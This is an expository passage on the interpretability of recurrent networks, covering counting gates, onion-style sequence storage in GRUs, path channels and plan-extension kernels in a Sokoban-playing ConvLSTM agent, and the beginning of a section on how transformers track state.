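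The third design, Gated DeltaNet, has separate gates but erases what it has stored under a given key before it writes there again. Hartl and colleagues expected this to interfere with counting too. They trained all the models on sequences of length 128 and tested them at length 2,048:

| Model | $a^nb^n$ | $a^nb^nc^n$ |
|---|---|---|
| xLSTM (version without recurrent layers) | 89.2% | 93.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 24.1% | 44.3% |
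| Gated DeltaNet | 82.0% | 32.2% |
| Gated DeltaNet, variant that allows negative values in its memory update | 98.3% | 23.3% |

The prediction about tied gates was correct on both tasks. The prediction about erasing was wrong on $a^nb^n$, where the Gated DeltaNet variant beat every other model, but correct on $a^nb^nc^n$. Hartl and colleagues, who include developers of xLSTM, report accuracies but no gate recordings. Checking the learned value of $a$ in the trained Mamba-2 models would show whether the tied gates caused them to fail.

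## Storing a sequence in a GRU

Some tasks require a network to store a whole list in order, rather than the single number a counter needs. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read a sequence of tokens and repeat it, and tested three hypotheses about how the networks store the sequence. The first two failed on the smallest networks, and the researchers arrived at the third by looking at the gates.

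### The repeat task

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 hidden units on a million sequences, each with one to nine tokens drawn at random from 30 symbols. After a marker that ended the input, the GRU had to output the same tokens in the same order. It received each token it produced as its next input, as a language model does when it generates text. On new sequences, the 48-unit networks were right 95% of the time, the 64-unit networks 97%, and the larger ones practically always.

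There are about 20 trillion possible sequences of nine tokens. A network that can repeat them must hold the whole sequence in its hidden state when the input ends. This makes the task a good test of probing, because the sequence is there whether or not a probe can find it.

### One subspace for each position

The first hypothesis was that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace of the hidden state. A linear subspace is a set of directions within a larger space, like a flat sheet within a room. If the third token has its own subspace, an experimenter can replace the contents of that subspace and change the third output without affecting the others.

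This is an application of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. The strong version covers all features, and the weak version covers some. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the strong version is easier to refute. Defenders of the weak version can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

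The test was a form of activation patching. Suppose the network reads K D M C in one run and B P A Q in another. Copying the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the second run into the first should make the network output B D A C. Subspaces don't have to line up with individual units, so Csordás and colleagues trained a rotation of the axes and assigned each rotated axis to at most one position. The swap always worked in networks with 1,024 units. It worked 91% of the time with 512 units, 18% with 256, and almost never with fewer.

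### Pairs of neighbouring tokens

The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of adjacent tokens, again in linear subspaces. For K D M C, the pairs are KD, DM and MC. Pairs suit a network that receives its own output as input: after producing D, it can look for the pair that starts with D and produce M. (It would need something more for K D K C, where two pairs start with K.)

Most tokens belong to two pairs, so the test had to replace both pairs. Csordás and colleagues changed only one token at a time, because changing several would have replaced most of the stored sequence. The test worked 97% of the time with 256 units and 54% with 128, but only 1% with 64 or 48. It also worked in the largest networks, but that isn't evidence that they store pairs, because it would also work in a network with a separate subspace for each token.

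The 256-unit networks show why the interventions were necessary. A linear probe recovered the sequence from their final hidden states 89% of the time, as the first hypothesis predicts, but swapping positions worked only 18% of the time. Stored pairs would explain both results, because a probe can read a token from a pair that contains it. The position swaps may also have failed more often partly because they changed about half the tokens at once, while the pair test changed only one.

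To check whether the method can find subspaces in a small network, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that received blank inputs while producing their output. The pair test worked 95% of the time in the 64-unit version, so small size alone doesn't stop the method from working. This doesn't settle the question for 48-unit networks, because the blank-input GRUs of that size didn't learn the task well.

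### What the gates suggested

Csordás and colleagues then looked at the update gates. In their notation, unlike that of Hupkes and colleagues, a gate at 1 overwrites a unit's old value.

In a 1,024-unit network, the gates shut abruptly, at different positions for different units. If a unit's gate shut just after the third token, the unit stored that token, so each position had its own set of units. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together. Each new token changed the state less than the one before, and no group of units was specific to one position.

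The GRU's equations show what this does to the stored sequence. If each proposed value depends only on the current token, the token at position $j$ ends up in the final state multiplied by

$$s_j = z_j(1-z_{j+1})(1-z_{j+2})\cdots(1-z_L)$$

where $L$ is the length of the sequence. With every gate at 0.5, three tokens end up at scales of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the newest is the strongest. For the oldest to be the strongest, the gates have to close as the sequence goes on. Gates of 0.90, 0.26 and 0.10 give scales of about 0.60, 0.23 and 0.10, each roughly 0.4 times the one before.

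The third hypothesis was that a token has the same direction at every position, and that its magnitude encodes the position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network recovers the tokens by peeling them off one at a time. The output layer picks the token with the largest magnitude, which is the first. The network then receives that token as its next input and subtracts it from the state, which leaves the second token with the largest magnitude.

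The hand-built GRU stack for nested brackets also stored several items in one number at shrinking scales, but it gave the newest item the largest scale, so the items came out in reverse order. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) describes another way to output stored items one at a time. Its networks held two points on a circle and compressed the representation of one while outputting the other.

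### Three tokens at shrinking scales

Suppose there are only two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the scales for three positions are 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The sequence B A B becomes

$$1\cdot(0,1) + 0.4\cdot(1,0) + 0.16\cdot(0,1) = (0.40,\ 1.16)$$

The second number is larger, so the first token is B. Subtracting 1 × B leaves (0.40, 0.16), so the next token is A. Subtracting 0.4 × A leaves (0, 0.16), so the last token is B.

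Now suppose a linear probe has to find the third token without peeling. The two numbers always add up to 1.56, so any weighted sum of them depends only on the first number, and all the probe can do is choose a cut-off:

| Sequence | First number in the state |
|---|---|
| B B B | 0.00 |
| B B A | 0.16 |
| B A B | 0.40 |
| B A A | 0.56 |
| A B B | 1.00 |
| A B A | 1.16 |
| A A B | 1.40 |
| A A A | 1.56 |

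A cut-off between 0.56 and 1.00 identifies the first token correctly in all eight sequences. The best cut-off for the second token is correct for six, and the best for the third is correct for only five because the third token alternates all the way down the table.

Subspace swaps fail for the same reason. Copying the first number from another run replaces information about all three positions. To change the middle token of B A B from A to B, an experimenter has to add 0.4 × (B − A), which gives (0, 1.56), the code for B B B. Changing a first token from A to B requires a step in the same direction that is 2.5 times as long.

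Csordás and colleagues built a toy model with a fixed ratio of 0.4, and all five trained copies solved the task perfectly. Any ratio below 0.5 keeps later tokens from outweighing an earlier one, however many there are. In practice, numerical precision limits how many tokens can be stored. At a ratio of 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007, while the 16-bit format Csordás and colleagues also tried can't represent differences much smaller than 0.004 near 1. Their GRUs still learned the code in that format, possibly because many units hold overlapping copies of it.

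### Testing the onion

To test the third hypothesis, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector $\mathbf{e}$ for each token and a scale $\mathbf{s}_j$ for each position, and replaced one token with another by changing the final state to

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{s}_j \odot (\mathbf{e}_{\text{new}} - \mathbf{e}_{\text{old}}), \qquad \mathbf{s}_j = \mathbf{g}\boldsymbol{\gamma}^j + \boldsymbol{\beta}j + \mathbf{b}$$

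The scale is mainly an exponential in $j$, and each unit has its own $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$. For a 64-unit network, the onion test has 2,176 adjustable parameters, about as many as the subspace tests, so it didn't succeed by being much more flexible.

| Hidden units | Repeats the sequence | Position subspaces | Pair subspaces | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
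| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Accuracy was only 21% when $\gamma$ and $\beta$ were fixed at 1 instead of learned, so how the scale changes with position matters.

The last column is high even for the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is because each unit has its own scale curve, so the intervention can imitate gates that shut at different times. But in the 64-unit networks with blank inputs, the intervention worked only 41% of the time, compared with 95% for the pair test. Even so, success on the onion test doesn't by itself show that a network uses an onion representation. The case that the small networks use one depends on the onion test working where both subspace tests fail, together with the gate recordings.

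No one has tested the gates' role directly. One test would be to force the gates to stay open at the fifth token, which should make that token too strong, so that it comes out early. The recordings also explain only how the sequence gets into the state. Csordás and colleagues don't identify which gates or weights subtract each token as the GRU outputs it.

### What a failed probe can mean

A linear probe recovered only 1% of sequences from the 64-unit GRUs. On a different task, a researcher might have concluded that the network didn't store the information. The arithmetic studies left this possibility open for the recursive result.

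A more powerful probe didn't help much, as a small non-linear network recovered only 4%. A probe designed for the onion, which reads the strongest token, subtracts it at the right scale and repeats, recovered 97%. Csordás and colleagues say it's impossible to decode an onion without feeding tokens back in. This seems too strong, because their own onion probe starts from only the final state. A large enough non-linear function could therefore do the same calculation in one go, although the ones they trained didn't learn to.

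The first two hypotheses were guesses about what a sensible procedure would store. The third came from the gates, so a fact about the implementation corrected a mistake about the algorithm. That fact also kept the third hypothesis narrow, which matters because an unrestricted non-linear map could make almost any algorithm seem to fit.

Linear interventions can mislead in the same way. *Curveball Steering* (2026) compared straight and curved changes to a language model's activations, and the curved ones changed behaviour more for three of four traits. For power-seeking in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the shift was 47% with a curved change and 16% with a straight one. A weak response to a straight change is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't represent a trait.

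A linear probe's success is also ambiguous. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two variables through an untrained network with random weights. At a width of about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly. Yet in wide networks of this kind, a linear function of the two variables explained only about a fifth of the variation in the activations.

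Whether the onion is "non-linear" depends on the definition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, where the activations are a weighted sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe can read each feature. The idealised onion is linearly represented but not linearly accessible. It is a sum of feature vectors, but the vector for "A in second place", 0.4 × A, points the same way as the vector for "A in first place", so a linear probe cannot read each one separately. The onion is therefore a clear counterexample to the claim that linear probes can read every feature a network uses, and a weaker one to the claim that networks build their states by adding vectors.

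### Do larger networks do this?

Onions may be a product of small networks. There are 270 combinations of token and position, and a 64-unit network has little room to give each one a readable direction. With more units, the same GRUs learned linear codes. In their introduction, Csordás and colleagues count the 128-unit networks among these, but their test results put those networks somewhere between onions and linear codes. An onion also works only for items that the network reads out in a fixed order. A transformer has less need for one, because attention can fetch earlier tokens directly.

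Csordás and colleagues answer that large language models are also short of dimensions, since they have to represent an enormous number of features in comparatively few. Garg and colleagues' results give this some support. If $k$ features are active at once, the number of units required for linear reading grows roughly as $k^2$, but for non-linear reading it need only grow roughly as $k$. A non-linear code could therefore reduce the number of units needed, but these results don't show that any language model uses one.

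The evidence from larger models is mostly about values represented along curves. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. A linear probe predicted the number of characters so far in the line with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line. This curve lies mostly within six dimensions. Replacing the activations in those dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found a similar curve, a helix, in Llama-3.1-8B.

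These codes are easier to work with than an onion representation, because the whole curve lies in a linear subspace that researchers can find and swap. Gurnee and colleagues still had trouble at first, because their early probes targeted quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) comes closest to a search for onions in larger models. It introduced a tool that repeatedly finds the strongest feature in a set of activations and subtracts it. On four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, this reconstructed the activations more accurately than standard tools did with the same number of features. The paper presents this as indirect evidence of features that linear methods miss. Neither this paper nor the studies of curves found positions coded by magnitude.

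A shape in the activations can also suggest the wrong code. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which suggests that points between Wednesday and Thursday stand for times in between. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the predicted hour, but moving it equally far off the circle, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model seems to treat the days as seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

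## Planning in a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban

The GRUs in the repeat task stored tokens they had already read, but a network that plays a puzzle game may also have to store moves it hasn't made yet. Researchers have looked for such moves in a network that plays Sokoban, first with probes and then by reading its channels and weights directly, so we can compare what each approach can find.

### The game and the network

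Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player must push every box in a walled grid onto a target. The player moves one square at a time, and walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The training levels have four boxes and an eight-by-eight playing area.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, DRC(3,3), a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and a small penalty at every step. The training was model-free, meaning that nobody built in the rules of the game or a procedure for looking ahead.

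The network's core is a stack of three LSTM layers. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one unit for every square of the board. To compute a unit's gates and proposed value, the layer takes weighted sums over the three-by-three patch of squares around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. A set of weights like this is called a kernel, and a layer that works this way is called convolutional. The network runs the whole stack three times before each move. Each run is called a tick, and the memory carries over between ticks and between moves.

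This layout tells a researcher where to look, because the natural place to store a fact about a square is the same position in the grid. It also limits how fast a path can grow, because a three-by-three kernel carries information only one square at a time. (A separate connection sends a summary of the whole board to every square, but a summary can't say where things are.)

### Why its behaviour suggested planning

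Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They expected a planning agent to cope with unfamiliar levels, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to think. DRC(3,3) did all three. After a billion training steps it solved 99% of new levels, while the best network they tested that was designed to imitate a planning procedure solved 84%. DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by only 3.5% when the number of boxes rose from four to seven. When trained on just 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 points worse on new levels than on its training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a version with one layer and one tick.

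Holding the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the network kept running, let it solve about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A plain LSTM without the board layout gained nothing. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of DRC(3,3) and found a gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps, even though every step reduces its reward. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles, so the agent probably circles to gain thinking time.

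All this fits both planning and a large set of rules of thumb that take a few steps to reach an answer, and success rates can't distinguish the two.

### Two maps of the future

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained another DRC(3,3) and probed it for a plan. They guessed that the plan would take the form of a map, and defined two target variables with a value for every square of the board:

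- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

If the agent is going to push a box right twice and then up once, the three squares the box leaves have the values "right", "right" and "up". These values depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers labelled the steps in each level only after the agent had finished it.

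The main probes were linear, with only 160 weights each. Each predicted a square's value from the 32 memory cells at that square in one layer. A larger version read the three-by-three patch around the square. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board instead of the network's activity. If a probe could compute the agent's future behavior from the layout alone, it would do well there too.

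Accuracy would be a poor measure, because for box pushes the right answer is "never" on roughly nine squares in ten. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given value and is usually right when it reports that value. Averaged over the five possible answers, with 1 as a perfect score, the results were:

| Target variable | Probe reads | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
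|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach | One square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach | Three-by-three patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push | One square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push | Three-by-three patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The larger patch roughly doubles the raw-board scores but raises the others much less. This suggests that the network stores most of its information about a square at that square's position.

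The one-square baseline is very easy to beat because its probe receives only which of seven things is on a square of the raw board, so it has to give the same answer for every box that isn't yet on a target. The patch baseline is fairer, and probes on the network's activity still beat it by a wide margin. Neither baseline shows how well a probe would do on an untrained network of the same design, whose random kernels would also gather information from distant squares. The closest control is a series of probes on copies of the network saved during training. Their scores rose mostly early on, but the copies also played differently, so the values the probes had to predict changed along with the network.

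Bush and colleagues also tested a rival hypothesis, that the network stores its plan as an ordered list of its next moves, up to ten moves ahead. Probes that read a whole layer, with 64 times as many weights, did only slightly better on these targets than probes on the raw board. Bush and colleagues consider the list hypothesis falsified. The result rules out a list in which each move has its own linear code, but the network might store a list in another form, like the onion codes in the previous section, which linear probes could hardly read.

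### Watching a plan form

Decoding the box map after every tick produces a series of snapshots. In one handmade level, the first snapshot shows a box going down a corridor by the shortest route. Pushing it that way would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box, and within two steps the map shows a longer route instead. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, a new route appeared in all five examples they show, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the map changed in only three of five.

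Those examples were hand-picked, but other tests were more systematic. On average over 1,000 levels, the decoded maps predicted the agent's later behavior steadily better over five thinking steps, or 15 ticks. In another test, the agent started next to a box that it could push straight onto a target, but doing so would seal off a corridor with another box and target at the far end. With corridors 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares long, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels. Each extra four squares required about one more thinking step, as one would expect if a path has to grow along the corridor before it can affect the first push.

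In the snapshots, paths grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. Bush and colleagues infer that the network has learned something close to a parallel bidirectional search. The snapshots alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a probe shows an arrow only once the evidence for it is strong enough. The network might instead become more certain of every part of a route at once, but fastest near the box and the target, where the route is easiest to guess. The arrows would then appear in the same order. Showing that activity at one square causes activity at the next requires examining the weights.

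### Steering the agent with probes

To check that the maps guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the memory cells along the short route, and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one:

$$\mathbf{g}'_{x,y} = \mathbf{g}_{x,y} + \mathbf{w}_k$$

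Here $\mathbf{g}_{x,y}$ holds the 32 memory cells at one square and $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the probe's weight vector for answer $k$. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They compared it with random vectors of similar size:

| Route and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
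| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because disrupting the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent take the only other one. The probe vectors did much better. One-square probes were most accurate at reading the box map in layer 2, but the intervention to change the map worked best in layer 3.

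In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on ordinary difficult levels. They changed the activity only at the square where the agent or box currently was, and tried to send it in each of the other three directions. By their most generous measure, which counts a success if any of the three attempts works, the box probe succeeded 82.5% of the time and the agent probe 20.7%, whereas Bush and colleagues had more success with the agent probe. Differences between the tests could explain this, since Bush and colleagues changed several squares, kept reapplying the change and used levels with a second good route. Also, an agent that is pushing a box mostly follows the box's route, so its own map matters only between pushes.

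A fairly accurate probe could also be of little use for changing the agent's behaviour. The probe that predicted which box the agent would push next had an F1 score of 0.74, slightly above the agent map's 0.72, but interventions using it succeeded only 15.1% of the time.

### Channels that hold the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went back to the 2024 network and looked at its channels one by one. The hidden state has 96 of them, 32 in each layer, and many turned out to be maps of future moves that a person can read without a probe:

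| Group | Channels | What they mark | Intervention success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares a box will leave in one particular direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares the agent will leave in one particular direction | 53.2% |
| Combined paths | 29 | Paths in two or more directions | – |
| Next move, local | 4 | The agent's next move, at its own square | 98.9% |
| Next move, pooled | 4 | The agent's next move, repeated across the board | 99.7% |
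| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | – |
| No label | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify | – |

They call the first three groups path channels. Reading them takes some preparation, because many of the maps are shifted a square or two relative to the board, and some mark a path with negative rather than positive values.

To test this sorting, they erased the values a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board and the remaining channels. Erasing the stored values of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing those of the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. To control for group size, they also erased the values of 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the effect of the 37 other channels.

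This ablation tests only whether a channel stores something the network needs later, so it can miss channels that matter for other reasons. Ablating the group that includes the pooled next-move channels reduced performance by only 10.5%, but editing those channels directly changes the agent's move 99.7% of the time. The network can recompute the next move at every step, so forgetting the old one does little harm. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the 21 unlabelled channels are unimportant.

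Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) conclude that the 2024 probes had found a representation that was predictive but not causal, because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The intervention scores support this criticism for the agent map, where the score rises from 20.7% with the 2024 probes to 53.2%. They hardly support it for the box map, where the scores are 82.5% and 86.3% and the margins of error overlap. The near-perfect scores for the next-move channels are less impressive than they look, because those channels sit just before the output.

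Another surprising result was that the plan passes from one move to the next mainly through the hidden state, which the kernels read and rewrite at every tick. When the researchers replaced the old contents of the memory cells with their averages at the first tick of every move, the solve rate fell by 21.3%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the network solved nothing. In the agreement network and the counters, by contrast, a memory cell with a forget gate close to 1 carried the information forward. Averaging the forget gate in the Sokoban network lowered the solve rate by only 2.7%, but this alone is weak evidence against storage in the memory cells, because averaging would not change a gate that always stays at 1. Bush and colleagues could still read plans from the memory cells of their network, which makes sense if its memory cells and hidden state look much alike, as they do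 in this one.

### How the kernels build a path

Because the researchers knew which channels held the plan, they could check the weights for the bidirectional search. They first combined the layers that process the picture of the board into a single set of kernels. Some of these kernels detect a box and mark a few squares leading away from it, and others detect a target and mark squares leading up to it.

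Other kernels then extend these beginnings. In a channel for rightward pushes, a forward kernel gives a square a positive value if the square to its left has one, and a backward kernel does the same from the right. Here is a simplified version with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, where an arrow means "push right from here":

| Round | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
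| 1 | → | | | | | → | |
| 2 | → | → | | | → | → | |
| 3 | → | → | → | → | → | → | |

The two halves of the path meet after three rounds, while a path growing only from the box would need six. The real network extends the path by more than one square per tick because each layer can add to it.

The forward kernel encodes the rule that a box pushed right moves one square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) therefore describe these kernels as part of a learned model of the game's rules, even though the training was model-free. Other kernels copy activity between channels for different directions, which lets a path turn. These kernels have smaller weights, so paths run straight until something stops them. Signals from the object channels and the board stop a path at walls and at its target.

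The clean patterns are averages over many kernels. Many of the individual kernels from one downward-push channel to another match the ideal pattern, but most don't. According to the paper, most of the mismatched ones are shifted or have an extra square or two.

The network then converts the finished box path into a move. Agent-movement channels copy the path one square behind the box, where the agent has to stand, and add a route from the agent to the box. The local next-move channels pick out the part of this route at the agent's square, and the pooled channels spread that move across the board for the output layers to use. After each move, kernels that detect the agent's new position erase the step the agent just took.

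### Pruning and choosing between paths

The output gate in this network ranges from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1, so it can turn a stored value negative. It does this at walls, and the extension kernels spread these negative values just as they spread positive ones. A path that runs into a wall therefore weakens from the blocked end backward.

In a 20-by-20 example, a path growing backward from the target reaches a fork. It continues straight, because the kernels for straight paths are stronger, then turns and hits a wall. Negative values spread back along this branch until the other branch replaces it and connects with the path from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the first branch remained and the network drew a route through the wall.

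They repeated this on cases from 512 levels in which a marked square had lost more than half its strength next to a square with a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss 85.1% of the time in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for imminent moves, where negative values also come from competition between directions. The test doesn't isolate the pruning effect, because the same kernels also spread positive values. A forced positive value would support its neighbour even if the negative one had done nothing. Setting the negative value to zero would remove it without adding that support.

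To choose between two open routes, the agent uses channels for imminent pushes in different directions, which suppress one another at each square until the strongest one prevails. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

Short routes normally win this competition because their halves meet sooner, not because the network compares the routes' lengths. The researchers started the network with two partial routes in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

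These results bear on whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network held competing plans at the same time or attached a value to each, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search in this sense. The 2025 results clearly show competing plans, but the evidence for evaluation is weaker. The researchers liken a path's strength to a value. That strength falls when the path is blocked, but otherwise it reflects how soon the path connects and some fixed preferences between directions. They also call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Whether it qualifies depends largely on whether this kind of competition counts as evaluating a plan.

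### Two pushes from the same square

Sometimes the agent has to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square. A single map can't show both pushes without confusing them. The network has short-term channels, which best predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels for moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. It stores the second push in a long-term channel, where the competition between directions doesn't affect it.

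Gates control the transfer from long-term to short-term channels. Until the push to the right is over, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the input gate of the short-term "down" channel (the paper labels this gate $j$ and uses $i$ for the proposed value). This blocks the signal that the long-term "down" channel keeps sending. After the first push, the "right" channel becomes inactive, the gate opens, and the signal for the second push enters the short-term "down" channel.

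This resembles the "remember flag" in the agreement network, a unit that controlled when other units could take in new information. The evidence is also of the same kind, since the researchers measured how much each channel contributed to the gate before and after the first push. They could test the mechanism by forcing the gate open early, which should make "down" compete with "right" too soon.

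### A change of weights for larger boards

The convolutional layers can run on a board of any size, but the output layers can't. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output layers with simple probes that predict the next move, and the network then solved some levels three to four times the area of its training boards. It still failed on simple zigzag corridors once the board reached 16 by 16, no matter how long it had to compute.

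The path channels show why. Activity fades as a path gets longer, and on a 40-by-40 board it doesn't reach beyond 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2. The network then solved zigzags up to 25 by 25 and a 40-by-40 version of the level with the fork. (The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the detailed results report success at 1.2 and show that at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop.)

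This is good evidence that fading paths caused the failures. Strengthening only the path channels' own kernels worked less well, so the evidence that those kernels are the whole mechanism is weaker.

### What the probes missed

The probes' box map is close to what the box-movement channels hold, and the weights confirm the probes' finding that paths grow from both ends. Much of what the probes missed follows from the choice of target variables. Bush and colleagues trained them to predict the next push from each square, so their map could not show a second push stored in a long-term channel. The probes also gave the same label, "never", to squares the network had ignored and squares it had marked as blocked, which hid the negative values the network uses for pruning.

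The main results come from one network. The researchers checked them on four more, trained from different random starting weights, by automatically labelling channels according to how well each one predicted future moves. They found between 28 and 36 channels for planned or next moves in each network, and all four had short-term and long-term paths and similar extension kernels. Most also showed the pattern of competition between directions. This supports the general design, but the researchers didn't repeat the ablations or the pruning test on these networks. Using probes, Bush and colleagues also found both maps in networks with other arrangements of layers and ticks, and in a 24-block network with no recurrence. In the 24-block network, the box map was clearest at about block 10 and the agent map at about block 16, which suggests that it also works on the boxes before the agent.

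Much of the original network remains unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each channel's activity from the current board and the agent's future moves. For the box-movement channels, the predictions correlated with the activity at 0.66 on average, accounting for a little under half of the variance. The researchers call these figures lower bounds because a linear prediction can't capture how a plan develops or which routes the network rejects. For the 21 unlabelled channels, the correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.16 when the prediction used only the current board. Those channels therefore seem to carry some information about the plan, but nobody has worked out what that information is or what it does.

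Some of the agent's behaviour is also unexplained. To save steps, it may push one box part of the way, work on another and then return to the first, but nothing in the known mechanism determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can change which plan the agent follows, for no apparent reason.

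## Tracking a changing state in language models

The Sokoban network has a recurrent memory, which was an obvious place for researchers to look for its plan. Transformers have no such memory. A transformer keeps a vector of activations for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer reads these vectors and adds to them. Information can therefore go through only as many rounds of processing as the model has layers, however long the text is. For example, if a text describes a hundred changes, a 12-layer transformer can't update a stored value a hundred times in a row.

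Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used probes and activation patching to find out what transformers do instead.

### Shuffling three objects

Their task is to follow a row of objects through a series of rearrangements. Here are four actions on three objects:

| Action | New order | Swaps needed | Parity so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C | – | Even |
| Swap the first two | B A C | 1 | Odd |
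| Swap the last two | B C A | 1 | Even |
| Move the first to the end | C A B | 2 | Even |
| Swap the first and last | B A C | 1 | Odd |

The parity of an order is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to reach it from the starting order. Three of the six possible orders are even and three are odd. Parity is much easier to compute than the order itself because it depends only on how many of the actions were odd, not on when they happened.

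The final order of the objects depends on the sequence of actions, but a network can group the actions. The first two together move the first object to the end, and the last two together swap the last two objects. Applying these combined actions to A B C gives B C A and then B A C, as before. So a network can combine the later actions before it has the result of the earlier ones.

Li and colleagues also used five objects, which can be arranged in 120 orders. Barrington proved in 1986 that many other problems, such as simulating a finite-state machine, can be turned into tracking five or more objects.

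### Four candidate algorithms

Li and colleagues compared four procedures:

- The **sequential algorithm** applies one more action in each layer.
- The **parallel algorithm** finds the order in a fixed number of layers, however many actions there are. This is possible for three objects, but for five the number of layers should have to grow with the sequence.
- The **associative algorithm** combines neighbouring actions, then neighbouring pairs, and so on. After layer $l$, each position holds the combined effect of the last $2^l$ actions, so seven layers are enough for 100 actions.
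- The **parity-associative algorithm** works out the parity in a few layers and finds the rest of the order by the associative method.

At every layer, the researchers trained one linear probe to predict the current order and another to predict its parity. For the patching test, they took two sequences that differ only in the first action and so end in different orders. They ran the model on the second sequence, but replaced one layer's activations at the first few positions with those from the first sequence. They then measured how far the answer moved towards the first sequence's answer.

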